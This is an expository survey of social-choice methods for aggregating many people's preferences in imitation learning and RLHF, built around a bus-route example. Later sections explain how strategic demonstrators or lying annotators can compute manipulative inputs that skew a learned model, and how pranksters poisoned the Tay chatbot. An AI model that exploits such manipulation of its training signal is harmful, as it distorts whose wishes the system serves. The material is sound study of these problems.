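These rules belong to one family, the generalised mean, which *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses. It raises each person's reward, which must be positive, to a power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. Setting q to 1 gives the average, letting q approach 0 gives the geometric mean (the Nash rule, when rewards are measured from the fallback), and letting q fall towards minus infinity gives the lowest reward. Lowering q therefore gives more priority to people who are badly off.

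The developer must also decide whether to apply the welfare function to each trip or to long-run averages. On any single trip, the highest cost to anyone is 14 on the fast road and 20.5 on the slow one, so an egalitarian who judges each trip separately always chooses the fast road. The 94% answer comes from first averaging each person's cost over many trips. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends the per-trip version when a single run matters most, and the long-run version when the policy runs repeatedly and rewards accumulate, which describes daily commuters better than tourists.

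### Harsanyi's argument for adding rewards

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that three fairly mild assumptions lead to a weighted sum:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
2. The group, or whoever chooses on its behalf, does too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility must then equal w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ plus a constant, where uᵢ is person i's utility. If the group also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

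The third assumption implies that the group's utility depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. The second implies that a lottery's group utility is the average of its outcomes' group utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so a 50:50 lottery between two outcomes falls halfway between them. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

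The egalitarian and Nash rules violate the second assumption. Both rank a mixture of roads above either road for certain, whereas an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture to every option in it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the assumption is wrong for groups, because a coin toss, unlike a fixed choice, gives each person a chance. That objection seems reasonable for the bus, and anyone who accepts it need not accept the theorem's conclusion.

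The theorem doesn't set the size of the weights, so accepting it doesn't settle which road to take. The slow road is the better choice if each type B passenger's weight is more than 3.75 times each type A passenger's. Equal weights also have to be justified. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which learns a separate reward for each party and then applies a welfare function, describes its equal weighting as "a modeling and normative choice".

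Long tasks add a complication when people differ in patience. Suppose one person's discount factor is 0.9 per step and another's is 0.99. In the sum of their discounted rewards, the patient person's relative weight grows by 10% per step and is 2.6 times as large after ten steps, so no fixed combination of their rewards can reproduce that sum. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves a general impossibility result of this kind. The problem can be solved with a reward that depends on the history as well as the current state and action.

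### No demonstration fixes the scale

Multiplying type B's costs by four doesn't change a type B driver's choices, but it makes the total cost 216 for always fast and 212 for always slow, which reverses the utilitarian choice. It also reverses the egalitarian choice based on raw costs, which depends on the zero point too. Adding 10 to both of type B's costs doesn't change their behaviour or the utilitarian choice, but it moves the egalitarian answer from 94% to 29%.

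Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of various kinds can reveal about a reward function. Optimal behaviour leaves its scale and much else undetermined. Choices between lotteries reveal more, but still not the scale. Assuming that people make random errors at a known rate does determine the scale, because someone who errs less often on the same choice must have more at stake. But the developer then has to know each person's error rate, which their choices alone don't reveal. Skalse and colleagues also warn that what noisy comparisons reveal depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

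In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) therefore look for rules that give the same answer however anyone's rewards are scaled. A simple approach is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. On the bus, type A then scores p and type B scores 1 − p. The sum of everyone's scores is highest when the bus always goes fast, and the lowest score is highest when p is 50%.

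This rescaling is itself a judgement about people, because it treats a mild preference for one road as equal to a terror of the other. It also depends on options that nobody wants. If getting lost becomes a possible policy, everyone's worst outcome changes, and the egalitarian answer moves from 50% to 39% even though the bus never gets lost.

Alamdari and colleagues go further and use only how people rank policies. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and measure the size of a set of policies by its volume. A policy's quantile for a person is the fraction of all policies that are no better for that person. The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest quantile across people is highest, which again gives 50% on the bus. They prove that every task has a policy that is, for everyone, at least as good as about 37% of all policies. Another of their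 rules lets any group with x% of the people veto x% of the policies. Type B vetoes the policies with the fastest 20% of values of p and type A vetoes the slowest 80%, leaving the 80:20 mix.

But volumes depend on how the developer describes the options. Suppose the fast road has two identical lanes and the developer lists them as separate actions. The max-quantile answer then rises from 50% to 71%, and the veto answer from 80% to 89%, though nobody's choices have really changed.

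In their experiments, an inspector watches five warehouses but can visit only one at a time, and each simulated person cares about some of the warehouses. Each person's penalties have a random scale. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone does equally well. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the index was 0.44 under the utilitarian rule, 0.29 under the egalitarian rule on raw rewards, and 0.02 under max-quantile. With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, the egalitarian rule produced slightly more inequality than the utilitarian rule (0.21 versus 0.20).

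Computing the Gini index on rescaled rewards, as here, assumes that the random scales are meaningless. If a large penalty meant that someone had more to lose, the utilitarian rule would have been right to favour them. The experiment is good evidence against summing rewards whose scales are arbitrary, but much weaker evidence against summing rewards that someone has made comparable by other means, such as asking people what they would give up to avoid each road.

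### Maximising the sum

Harsanyi also argued for the sum by imagining someone who will be one of the ten passengers, with an equal chance of being each. Their expected cost is 13.2 if the bus always goes fast and 17.6 if it always goes slow, so out of self-interest they would choose the fast road. The sum also accounts for how strong each preference is. If type B's fear of the fast road really were four times as strong, the two type B passengers would rightly outweigh the other eight.

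This advantage disappears without comparable scales. When everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1 and there are two roads, maximising the sum is the same as taking a majority vote.

A related approach infers the weights each person places on features and averages them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) did this with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people on Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton studied how often averaging produces the minority's preferred choice when the minority and majority disagree. In their model, the members of each group share one weight vector, all vectors have length 1, and the disputed choices vary evenly in every direction.

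If an imitator averages the two groups' reward vectors, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, even when everyone is honest. The average lies between the two groups' vectors, and the minority's success rate is the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. This rate falls as the groups disagree more. A 20% minority wins 15.6% of disputes when the vectors are at right angles, but only 6% when they are at 150 degrees, because most of the minority's contribution then cancels against the majority's.

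The angle between type A's and type B's weights is 58 degrees, so type B would win 18% of disputes if there were many different ones. But the same dispute comes up every day, and with the averaged weights the bus takes the fast road every time.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found a similar pattern in Moral Machine data. An averaged model performed much like approval voting, in which the option with the most supporters wins, which suggests a bias towards majority opinion. Taking the median weight on each feature would not help, because the median across the ten passengers is type A's weight, so type B loses every dispute. Feffer and colleagues point out that following one randomly chosen person gives each group its share, but they report the objection that this leaves too much to chance for momentous decisions. A bus that runs daily can avoid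 the lottery by following a timetable with eight fast days and two slow ones in every ten.

### Protecting the worst-off

The political philosopher John Rawls thought people who didn't know their place in society would want to protect its worst-off position rather than bet on the average. On this view, the person with the most to complain about has just as strong a claim when few others share it. An egalitarian bus therefore takes the same mix of roads whether type B makes up two passengers in ten or two in a thousand.

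*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. The paper first proves a lower bound on how badly one shared reward serves a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. The share alone has a modest effect. Because the bound is proportional to one minus the share, it less than doubles when a group falls from 50% of the data to 5%.

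The method uses expectation-maximisation to group people and learns a separate reward model for each group. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group whose expected reward is currently lowest and improving the model for that group, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

In a small test, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min method produced short, positive ones. A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate three pairs of annotator groups with different tastes. As the majority grew to ten times the size of the minority, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences,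 chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's.

| Training | Majority's win rate, three pairs | Minority's win rate, three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1%, 54.0%, 56.0% | 45.1%, 46.0%, 45.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 53.7%, 55.9% | 52.0%, 54.0%, 52.6% |
| Max-min | 57.5%, 54.5%, 57.8% | 60.0%, 56.0%, 55.6% |

Balancing the data accounts for nearly two-thirds of the minority's average gain, so a developer with few resources might try that first. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a point or two mean little.

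The majority lost nothing in this table, but the same method would make the majority worse off in the bus example, because the bus can't take both roads, whereas a review can be both positive and short. Reducing the largest loss there means going fast on 48% of trips, which raises type A's cost from 13 to 16.9 and the total from 132 to about 155. The method would raise each type A passenger's cost by the same amount even if there were a thousand of them and only one type B passenger.

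The rule is risky in practice for two reasons. First, comparisons reveal only differences in reward, not where each group's zero lies, and moving the zero can change which group counts as worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common reference point, such as each group's reward from the starting model. Second, the rule can give any group the clustering step finds a large influence on the imitator. If a few lost drivers end up in a cluster of their own, the learner may treat them as the worst-off group and train the imitator to take wrong turnings. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

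### Representing groups in proportion

Proportional rules give each group influence in proportion to its size. The argument for them is partly political, since a fifth of the passengers seems entitled to some influence, and partly practical, since the rules don't require comparing one person's losses with another's.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to achieve this from anonymous comparisons. For each option, they find the rival that beats it most often and compute u, the share of people who prefer the option to that rival. Everyone who likes the option best prefers it to that rival, so their share of the population can't be larger than u. The method chooses each option with probability proportional to its u. With two roads, u is 0.8 for fast and 0.2 for slow, so the result is exactly the 80:20 mix. RLHF without a penalty for straying from the starting model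 would always choose the fast road.

With more options, the match is only approximate. Suppose the road with features (12, 5) opens, and everyone ranks it second. Its u is 0.2, and the method now takes the fast road 67% of the time and each of the others 17%. Both types lose a sixth of their share to the new road. Some such loss is unavoidable, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that with M options, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share.

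They also prove that proportionality is incompatible with always choosing an option that beats every other in a majority vote. A setting in their method lets the developer move gradually from one aim to the other. They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choices beat a random film 78% of the time, but some groups' favourites never appeared. The fully proportional version's choices beat a random film 60% of the time, and every group received at least 49% of its share.

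The results for language models were less clear. When a three-billion-parameter model learned to name favourite colours from 1,000 simulated people, the worst-served group received 9% of its share, compared with none under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method. On general instructions with GPT-4.1 as the annotator, the worst-served group received 14%, compared with 13% under DPO, when groups wanted different levels of expertise, and 50%, compared with 38%, when they wanted different styles. The researchers attribute part of the lack of clarity to noise from the annotating model.

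In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep several reward functions instead of one policy. They call a weighted set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the functions that favor each response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the passengers, type A's and type B's reward functions with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are perfectly calibrated. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed grows only in inverse proportion to the average squared error allowed, regardless of the number of annotators. Their learner adds one reward model at a time, trains it on the disagreement that the earlier models don't capture, then readjusts the weights.

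They tested this on four datasets of between 3,217 and 263,256 comparisons each, three from human annotators and one from model-based scores. Two to four reward models were usually enough to match the split of opinion better than any single reward function could. A single function is easy to beat on this measure because it can only predict that everyone prefers the same response. When 63% of people prefer one response, its squared error is at least 0.37², or about 0.14.

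Calibration also doesn't guarantee that any of the reward functions belongs to a real person. Suppose 20% of people prefer the slow road and 20% want to avoid tolls. Anonymous comparisons can't show whether these are the same people, so a calibrated set may include a reward function that prefers the slow road but doesn't penalize tolls, even if no real person has those preferences.

Halpern and colleagues show how to remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration, but their method can remove a minority's reward function. They score a reward function by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and remove it if its score exceeds a chosen multiple of the lowest possible score, plus an allowance for calibration error. Type B's reward function disagrees with annotators four times as often as type A's. With perfect calibration, any multiple below four removes type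 B's reward function, and the bus takes the fast road again.

### From comparisons to demonstrations

The methods of Chakraborty, Kim, Halpern and their colleagues all learn from comparisons. Demonstrations make proportional representation easier in one respect. Kim, Zhang and colleagues can't recover how many people rank each option first from comparisons, but if each demonstrator took their favourite route, the developer can count how many took each one. An imitator that copies a randomly chosen demonstrator for a whole trip then takes each route with probability equal to the share of demonstrators who favour it.

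A demonstration of the fast road doesn't reveal how a type A driver feels about the slow one, whereas a comparison shows what someone thinks of an option even if they would never choose it. The max-min and utilitarian rules need this information, so a developer who has only demonstrations must first infer a reward function for each group, and that inference is ambiguous. Demonstrating also takes skill, while a nervous passenger who could never drive the slow road can still say that they prefer it.

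If passengers travel separately, the developer may not have to choose one trade-off for all of them. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, learn from a crowd's comparisons of whole trajectories without knowing who made them. They turn each trajectory into a vector, subtract the rejected trajectory's vector from the preferred one's, and find the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers to a few comparisons set that user's weight on each direction, and reinforcement learning then produces a policy for the resulting reward.

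On a simulated highway with separate rewards for speed, keeping right and avoiding collisions, the method predicted 79% of new users' choices, compared with 70% for a single reward model and 85% for a version that knew the annotators' identities. In a simulated kitchen where users wanted one of two tasks, the method predicted 90% of choices, but its policy completed the right task only 33% of the time, compared with 83% for the version that knew identities. With four tasks, the success rates were 5% and 66%. Predicting users' preferences accurately was evidently not enough to produce a policy that satisfied them. Each simulated user also cared about only one objective, which is simpler than trading time against risk. Kalra and colleagues leave learning from demonstrations to future work.

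### Who counts as a demonstrator

Every rule so far treats the group of ten people as fixed. Someone who is not in the data has no weight under any of these rules, because the imitator would behave the same way whatever that person wanted.

The omission can change the outcome. Suppose cyclists use the fast road and bear the same risk as the passengers, with weights of (0, 1). Each would have a cost of 6 when the bus takes the fast road and 1 when it takes the slow one. If costs are comparable between people, nine cyclists are enough to make the slow road the utilitarian choice. The egalitarian answers wouldn't change, because a cyclist never has the highest cost or the largest loss. A rule that protects the worst-off can therefore give no weight to moderate harm to a large group.

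Demonstrators may also differ from the people who later use the system. The eight-to-two split in the data might only reflect who answered the advertisement. If half of the passengers are type B, the slow road scores slightly higher under the utilitarian rule, and the fast road scores higher only if type A makes up more than 52%. Moral Machine's 1.3 million visitors also selected themselves and were not a sample of the people driverless cars will put at risk.

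Fickinger and colleagues describe a case where nobody had settled whose wishes counted. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay to learn from conversations on Twitter. Its creators wanted it to talk like a normal person, while its users mostly wanted entertainment. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks, partly by sending so many messages. A rule that weighted every message equally would have favored the pranksters and given no weight to the people the remarks insulted, who had supplied no data.

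Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can solve this. They want disadvantaged groups to have a say in the decision itself, through discussion as well as voting, and they note that crowdsourced dilemmas lose the local context that people's judgements depend on. For the bus, this could mean asking cyclists what risk they will tolerate before collecting any demonstrations. If they set a cap of 3 on the expected risk, the bus could take the fast road on at most 40% of trips. With the original costs, all four rules in the first table would then give exactly 40%, so the cap would remove the disagreement between the welfare functions.

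## Demonstrators who act to steer the imitator

The methods so far assume that demonstrators behave as they would if nobody were learning from them. That may not be true on the bus. Multiplying type B's costs by four moved the utilitarian choice from the fast road to the slow one, so a type B passenger who knows how the developer will use the recordings has a reason to seem more frightened than they are. Type A passengers have a similar reason to seem more impatient.

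### Learning as a game

Fickinger and colleagues call this situation a multi-principal assistance game: one machine acts for several people (its principals) without knowing their reward functions. In the version closest to imitation learning, each of N people has a private reward function Rᵢ and demonstrates one trajectory τᵢ. The machine then produces a trajectory of its own, aiming to maximise a social welfare function of the rewards it has inferred, in this case their sum. Each person cares only about their own reward, so they choose the demonstration that maximises the expected value of

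Rᵢ(g(τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_N))

where g is the rule that turns everyone's demonstrations into the machine's trajectory.

A rule is straightforward if each person has a demonstration that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever everyone else demonstrates. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that a straightforward rule must be a lottery over duple rules, which can each produce only one of two fixed outcomes, and unilateral rules, which each let one person choose from a menu of lotteries and ignore everyone else. Fickinger and colleagues apply this theorem to demonstrations, under the technical condition that each demonstration is the dominant choice for a range of reward functions.

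With three or more roads, the theorem implies that any rule that weighs one person's preferences against another's, as the utilitarian and egalitarian rules try to do, can be manipulated. Some straightforward rules still seem acceptable, although Fickinger and colleagues conclude that none are. Following one randomly chosen demonstrator for a whole trip is a lottery over unilateral rules, and it meets both pool benchmarks. A majority vote between the fast and slow roads is a duple rule. With only those two roads, a type B driver gains nothing by taking the fast one, and exaggerating is possible only with a third.

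### Computing a strategic demonstration

Some voting rules are hard to manipulate in practice because finding a useful lie takes too much computation. Fickinger and colleagues show that a maximum entropy learner lacks this protection. Because the fitted model matches the pooled mean, a strategic demonstrator can work out the expected features of the policy they would most like, μᵢ, and try to bring the pooled mean as close to μᵢ as possible. They choose τᵢ to minimise

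‖f(τᵢ) − (Nμᵢ − the sum of everyone else's features)‖²

The expression in brackets gives the features of a demonstration that would move the mean exactly to μᵢ. Usually no trajectory has those features, so the demonstrator chooses the one whose features are closest. Fickinger and colleagues solve for how often the demonstration should take each action in each state at each time, with linear constraints that keep these frequencies physically possible. This is a least-squares problem, solvable in polynomial time.

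Suppose the ten drivers could also crawl through back streets, with features (40, 0). This route costs a type B driver 8, compared with 6 for the slow road, and costs a type A driver 40, so it is neither type's first choice. If the other nine drivers are honest, one type B driver's target is 10 × (20, 1) − (100, 49) = (100, −39). Of the three roads, the back streets are closest to this target, so the procedure recommends them.

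Fickinger and colleagues tried their solver on a 5 × 6 grid with three features, 40 steps and two people, the first of whom had reward weights of (0.9, 1, 0). The first person did best by being honest when the other person's weights were (1, 0, 0), but when they were (0, 0, 1), the solver found a dishonest trajectory that it scored higher than the honest one. The first person's best demonstration therefore depended on the other person's weights, as one would expect from Gibbard's theorem.

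### When exaggeration pays

Whether crawling helps the type B driver depends on how the imitator uses the pooled mean. Under exact average matching with linear rewards, a driver's own trip adds one tenth of its cost to that driver's expected cost, whatever the others do, so the best demonstration is the trip the driver likes most. Crawling moves the mean from (12, 5) to (14, 4.9), closer to the type B driver's ideal of (20, 1), but raises that driver's expected cost from 12.4 to 12.6. The least-squares procedure scores the two extra minutes as an improvement because they reduce the distance to the ideal, although the driver dislikes them.

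An imitator that infers one reward function and then optimises it is easier to exploit, because the demonstrator only has to change the inferred trade-off. Suppose drivers choose among driving styles scored on speed and safety relative to ordinary driving, and the available styles form a circle of radius 1. If we scale each driver's weights on speed and safety to length 1, their favourite style lies in the direction of those weights and earns them a reward of 1. Type A's favourite is about (0.9, 0.4) and type B's is about (0.1, 1.0).

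With one driver of each type, a maximum entropy learner infers weights in the direction of the pooled mean. If both drivers are honest, this direction is halfway between their favourites. If the type B driver instead demonstrates (−0.8, 0.6), a style so slow that it is even less safe than type B's favourite, the mean points exactly at type B's favourite. The table gives the type B driver's reward from the imitator.

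| Type B driver's demonstration | Imitator matches the mean | Imitator optimises the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite style | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Least-squares solution | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Full exaggeration, (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Fickinger and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that a demonstrator can compute a best response to a maximum entropy learner in polynomial time. In an earlier version of the work, they specify that the learner pools the trajectories, infers one reward function and executes a policy that optimises it. A demonstrator can benefit from exaggerating to that learner, as the right-hand column shows. But the least-squares solution is not quite the best response, and the earlier version describes the solver as heuristic and the feature mean as a proxy for the learner's behaviour. If the imitator instead follows the fitted random policy, and so matches the mean,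 the same solution leaves the demonstrator worse off. The proposition is therefore a good reason to worry about imitators that optimise an inferred reward, but not about those that match the average exactly when rewards are linear.

Two honest drivers each get a reward of 0.88 from the optimising imitator but only 0.77 from the matching one, because the optimiser finds a compromise that neither of them demonstrated. Group size also limits how much drivers can gain by exaggerating. With eight type A drivers and two type B drivers, the type B drivers could raise their reward only from 0.68 to 0.73, even by acting together.

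### Demonstrations with consequences

Fickinger and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations that matter to the demonstrators themselves, which they call a collegial mechanism. A driver who has to live with the trip they record maximises the expected value of

βRᵢ(τᵢ) + Rᵢ(g(τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_N))

where β is the weight they put on their own trip relative to the machine's. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, Fickinger and colleagues state that every rule is straightforward when β > M. Lying costs the demonstrator at least one unit of reward on their own trip, which counts for β, and they can't recover more than that from the machine. However, they define M as the largest reward for a single step, and over T steps the machine's trajectory could be worth up to MT. The argument works if M is the limit for a whole trajectory. Otherwise the threshold should be MT.

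When rewards aren't whole numbers, a safe threshold for β is the most reward a demonstrator could gain from the machine's behaviour, divided by the least they could lose by lying. For a type B driver choosing among the three roads, the lie that loses the least reward is to crawl, which loses 2, and the machine's choice can change the driver's reward by at most 8. Any β above 4 therefore keeps type B drivers honest. For type A drivers, the threshold is 27/7.5 = 3.6.

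Smaller values of β also help. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, where the most popular option wins and ties are broken at random. Each person's rewards for the options add up to 1. Suppose one of the other voters picks your second choice and the other picks your third. Voting for your favourite creates a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while voting for your second choice makes it win. You should therefore lie if your second choice is worth more than 1/3 to you, which is true for a third of all possible reward functions. If you also receive the option you vote for, with β = 1, you should lie only if twice the value of your second choice exceeds the value of your favourite plus 1/3. That is true for a ninth of all possible reward functions. Someone with rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie in the ordinary vote, but not if they also received the option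 they voted for.

In the grid experiment, the strategic person became honest once β exceeded about 100, and social welfare rose significantly. Such a high value may be hard to achieve, because β is lower the longer the machine stays in use. If a month of someone's driving trains a car that they will ride in for five years, β is about 1/60. But these thresholds cover the worst case. One driver among thousands will rarely change the outcome, so lying may not be worth the trouble even when β is small, though an organised group has much more influence.

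Even when people demonstrate honestly, the machine can't learn about a good compromise that nobody demonstrates. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also propose a scheme in which the machine gives people an action's reward only the first time they choose it, so that they work down their list of preferences.

### Driving logs and paid annotation

Logs of ordinary driving come close to the ideal, because drivers who exaggerate their preferences lose time and take on risk. Reports to a navigation app are less trustworthy, because a false one takes only seconds to file. Brasuell (2016), in *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods*, describes a Maryland resident who became an impostor on the app Waze because so many cars were using his street. According to a Waze spokesperson quoted in Schneier on Security's *Waze Data Poisoning* (2016), the app can tell when a user isn't moving, and the next ten drivers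 will correct a fake accident report. Those corrections come from people who actually drove down the street.

Real behaviour can still be strategic when each action requires little sacrifice and the system learns from it for a long time. For example, a listener might skip a song they like to avoid weeks of unwanted recommendations. In the survey for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), nearly half of participants said they had tried to steer real recommendation systems. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want too much more of it.

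Paid annotators usually have almost no stake in the response they choose, so β is close to zero. Most may also have little stake in the finished model, in which case carelessness is a bigger problem than strategy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations often express no real preference. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. However, an annotator with an agenda loses nothing personally by pursuing it.

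Developers could also pay people in ways that reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction schemes, which use payments that can elicit truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answers. But *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that most payment schemes cover a single round of feedback, while repeated rounds give workers more room to manipulate.

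People will sometimes give up money to teach a machine, so making demonstrations costly doesn't guarantee that they will behave as they ordinarily would. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had participants accept or reject proposed splits of $10, where rejection left both sides with nothing. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even when only other people would encounter the AI. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, however, because they were paid only 5% of their earnings from one round. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five more studies and found that the change persisted after training had stopped. These participants may have been showing how they wanted a machine to treat people, in which case they were arguably not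 lying. The theory doesn't cover them because it assumes that people apply the same selfish reward function to their own behaviour and the machine's.

### What honesty costs

When people have little stake in their own answers, a developer can try to make the learning rule strategyproof, so that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that a single annotator who lies when comparing outputs can ruin a method that maximises the sum of rewards. In their example, the liar slightly prefers an option that is worthless to everyone else. That option has a lot of a feature nobody cares about, so the liar pretends to care about the feature enormously. The learner then chooses that option, which gives the liar a tiny gain but reduces total welfare from nearly the maximum to almost zero.

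They also prove that in the worst case a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of annotators. This can happen when each person has a different favourite worth 1 to them, and everyone shares a second choice worth almost 1. The shared choice is worth nearly k in total, but by Gibbard's theorem no strategyproof rule can reliably select it. With ten people, the loss can reach nine-tenths of the possible welfare.

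Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates each person's weights, takes the median on each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The sign of the median then determines whether the policy seeks or avoids a feature, and a person who misreports the sign of their own weight can only push the policy in the direction they don't want. Estimation error leaves some incentive to lie, but this incentive shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons.

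This assumption avoids the conflict between type A and type B drivers rather than resolving it, because an imitator that could set time and risk independently would minimise both. The claim that the method approaches the best total welfare as the number of annotators grows also relies on the median approaching the mean, which may not happen when preferences are skewed. In a population that is 80% type A, the median stays at type A's weights however many drivers join.

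Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that following a randomly chosen person is strategyproof when rewards are linear. By randomising its answers, a single model can at least approximately match the expected welfare each person gets from this lottery. They also show that ordinary RLHF on noisy comparisons gives people an incentive to overstate how strongly they feel. In this setting, though, the most a person can exaggerate is to choose their favourite option every time, which is also the best honest demonstration under average matching.

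Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices to measure how much welfare is lost to ensure honesty. They compared the random-person rule with the policy that maximises total welfare, measuring welfare as the improvement over a coin toss between the two options. The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people who prefer each option.

| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
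|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The rule loses more where people disagree more, and in the worst case it can lose almost all the available welfare. These figures probably overstate the loss in practice, because the comparison assumes that people would still answer honestly under the welfare-maximising policy. On the same measure, a bus that follows a random passenger loses 40%. Its total cost is 140.8, compared with 132 for always taking the fast road and 154 for tossing a coin.

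A separate majority vote on each choice is also strategyproof. In the bus example, it loses no welfare, although type B passengers never get the slow road.
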